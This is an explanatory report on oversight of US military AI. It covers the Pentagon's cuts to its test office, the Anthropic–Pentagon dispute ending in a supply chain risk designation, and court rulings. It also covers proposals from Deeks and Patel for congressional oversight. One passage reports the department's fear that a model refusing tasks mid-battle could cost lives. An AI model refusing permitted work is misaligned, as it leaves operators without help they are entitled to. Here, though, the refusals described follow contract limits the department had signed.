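Seven months before the strategy, Hegseth had cut staff at the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees trials of major weapons. Congress created the office more than 40 years ago because the armed services seemed to be testing weapons poorly and telling lawmakers too little, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). Operational tests show whether a weapon is useful in combat, which is harder to establish than whether it meets its specification. For example, an AI system might recognise tanks in clear photographs but fail in smoke or when a tired operator trusts it too much.

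On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight, says this removed more than half the staff, which implies the office had more than 90 people before. Hegseth also stopped it from hiring the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise. He said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

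Congress set up the office because it did not trust the armed services' own tests, though some of the office's work may well have duplicated them. In October 2025 Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts dangerous and told Hegseth there was no evidence that the department had assessed their effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

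There appears to be no published measurement of how the cuts have affected AI testing. The law still requires the office to oversee tests of programmes above certain costs, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive that requirement, which also covers smaller programmes that the office or the defence secretary designates. A commercial model that the department rents and updates every few months might fall below the cost threshold, so oversight of its tests could depend on whether the office, with a much smaller staff, chose to designate it.

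### Anthropic's usage limits

The strategy also led to a dispute with Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract did not allow the military to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon originally accepted these limits, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). But in January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days, and Anthropic's limits conflicted with that language.

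Tension grew after reports that American forces had used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. According to a Lawfare podcast, people at Anthropic reportedly asked about the operation, and their questions alarmed Pentagon officials. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

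### What the Defense Production Act permits

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and gives the president several powers over private industry. The government regularly uses the mildest, which lets it put its orders ahead of other customers'. Applied to Claude, this power would give the military priority access to the same service that everyone else buys.

Under a stronger power, the president can make companies accept contracts and can decide how they distribute materials, services and facilities. During the Korean War the government used it to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents had barely used the power to allocate goods since then. President Biden used a separate part of the act, for gathering information, to make AI companies report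 on their training runs.

Lawyers disagree about whether the government can demand a product that a company does not sell. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think it can. Baker thinks Congress would have had to authorise such demands clearly. The regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

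They also disagree about what counts as a new product. The government could argue that Claude without the usage limits is the same model on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of what it sells and that nobody can buy Claude without them. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the act slightly favours the government.

The government's case would be weaker if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing such tasks, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The order might also breach the First Amendment's protection of free speech, if courts decided that training a model expresses the developer's views. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused to order this, but that case involved a different law that gave the government less power.

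A company that disobeys an order under the act risks criminal penalties, so Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and gone to court at once. The threat could also work without a court case. Other AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

The Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that President Trump invoked part of it on 22 October, so the administration evidently still considers at least that part to be in force.

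### The supply chain designation and two court rulings

The administration had apparently dropped the threat by Friday 27 February, according to Lawfare. Hegseth instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He gave the military six months to stop using Claude. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that it is hard to call a product both a danger to national defence and so essential that the government must seize it.

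On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two separate laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached opposite results on the same facts:

| | Federal court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
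| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the department punish Anthropic for speaking out? | Yes | No, it acted because contract talks had failed |
| Result | Permanent ban on using the designation | Designation stands, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that Lin called the supply chain risk designation unlawful retaliation.

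The appeals court considered only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. Two incidents persuaded the majority. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break the company's terms. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this law applies only to malicious suppliers. The majority agreed that the department had skipped legally required steps before the designation, but ruled that this had made no difference, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

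The ruling could also affect how developers make models safe. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. On that reasoning, training a model to refuse dangerous requests could give the department a legal ground for excluding its developer. The law firm asks whether a transport contractor would also become a risk if it refused to send its staff into a war zone without protection.

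On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected this one to, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

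For now, the department can order its contractors to remove Claude from their work for it. That same day, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". The military had used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran, which began within days of the designation. In May, Michael had described Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding software weaknesses, as a separate national security matter for the whole government.

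### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

Michael argues that a military supplier cannot forbid military work. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, though most accounts describe two narrower limits. Elected officials also have a mandate that a company's managers lack, a point that also arises in the debate over who should control AGI. If each supplier wrote its own rules of war, commanders would have to check a different contract for every tool, and a company could change its terms when it changed its chief executive.

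This is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, but a weaker one for punishing a company that kept to terms the department had signed. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, argued that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies what officials were willing to do to them.

"Any lawful use" also limits secret work less than the phrase suggests, because the executive's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful there and few cases reach a judge. A supplier is one of the few outsiders that may learn of a secret use and can impose a consequence by refusing to continue. Congress and the public learned of the disagreement over surveillance and autonomous weapons because Anthropic refused the new terms and spoke publicly about it.

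Suppliers are an unreliable check, however. Other companies accepted the terms that Anthropic refused. Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November, and a smaller company that depended on Pentagon contracts would have found refusal much harder. If Anthropic cannot alter Claude on military networks, it may also see little of what the military does with Claude there. A classified contract could also stop a company from explaining publicly why it refused.

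A refusal is therefore more useful for alerting elected representatives than for settling what the military may do. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write the rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Those rules would bind both officials and suppliers. If they had already existed, Anthropic would have had less reason to insist on its own limits, and Hegseth would have had less reason to threaten the company.

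### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor, describes the wider problem as two black boxes, one inside the other, in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box* and a summary of the same title in Just Security. The outer box is the secrecy of national security work. Classification keeps decisions from the public, Congress has too few expert staff, and judges usually defer to the president. The inner box is the AI system, whose users and even programmers generally cannot see why it made a particular recommendation.

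If an aircraft bombs the wrong building in an ordinary secret programme, an investigator with a clearance can ask the officer in charge why he chose it. If the officer followed a model's list of likely targets, he can show the investigator the list but cannot explain why the building was on it. A private company trained the model, perhaps on data the department never saw. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) points out that members of Congress may not know AI was involved, so they may not think to ask about it.

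The comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because human judgement is opaque too, and an officer's memory may change after an accident. Engineers can rerun a model on the same images and test whether adding smoke or moving a vehicle changes its output. This requires someone to have kept the inputs and the exact version of the model, and an independent tester to have permission to use them.

Deeks wants a law on high-risk national security AI, setting rules and requiring reports to Congress, as existing law does for covert action. She would also ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons and create a joint committee on AI. Patel supports the aim but doubts that the covert action model fits. A covert operation is a single event that the president can report, while an AI system that helps run a headquarters works all day. Congress would have to decide which of the system's thousands of outputs were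 worth reporting.

### Congressional committees and contractors

The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon, and the intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies. Both can hold closed hearings, and the armed services committees receive the reports on special access programmes. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Adam Smith is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee and Jack Reed its Senate counterpart, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Senator Ed Markey predicted that Democrats would issue so many subpoenas that they would need "to plant new forests" for the paper (quoted in Lau et al.).

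Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that in November Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House of any request from Congress about their government work, and to work with the White House on the response. The instruction cannot cancel a subpoena, but it could slow contractors' answers and discourage them from volunteering what they know, including things about military AI that officials may not tell Congress.

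### Inspectors general, the privacy board and the 2024 memorandum

Inspectors general can see classified records, and the Defense Department's inspector general exposed weak reasons for secrecy in the Timberwind rocket programme. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. The office remains, but its next head knows how easily a president can remove an inspector general. In July 2025 Patel wrote that the administration was making sweeping cuts to oversight staff, and she wanted Congress to set minimum staffing levels.

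The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a small agency inside the executive branch that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Its members have security clearances, and Deeks suggests it as a model for an expert board on AI. In January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, leaving it with one member and no quorum. It still published a report that year on facial recognition at airports. Even a full board would need a broader mandate and more staff to examine military AI.

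Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to make an annual list of the AI systems that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, but did not require them to publish it. Their AI oversight staff also had to write annual reports and release as much of them as practicable. Patel treated the memorandum as still in force in July 2025, but a president can revoke it without asking Congress. Hegseth cannot revoke it, but in January he ordered changes to the department's own AI guidance to match his strategy. That guidance includes a 2023 directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate".

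### The defence authorisation acts

Congress's strongest means of restoring these checks is the annual defence authorisation act. The act for 2025 required yearly reports on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 required the department to set up a team to write common standards for assessing AI models, and a steering committee to study more advanced AI, including AGI. These provisions give Congress more information, and the standards could make testing more consistent, but nobody outside the department gains the power to stop it from using a model.

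The 2027 bill could go further. In the summer, a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had not got beyond committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged members to include strong limits in the final text. On 1 December lawmakers were still trying to add provisions on chip exports. If Congress does not finish the bill before its term ends on 3 January, the Senate committee's rules will lapse, and Smith and Reed will have to start again.
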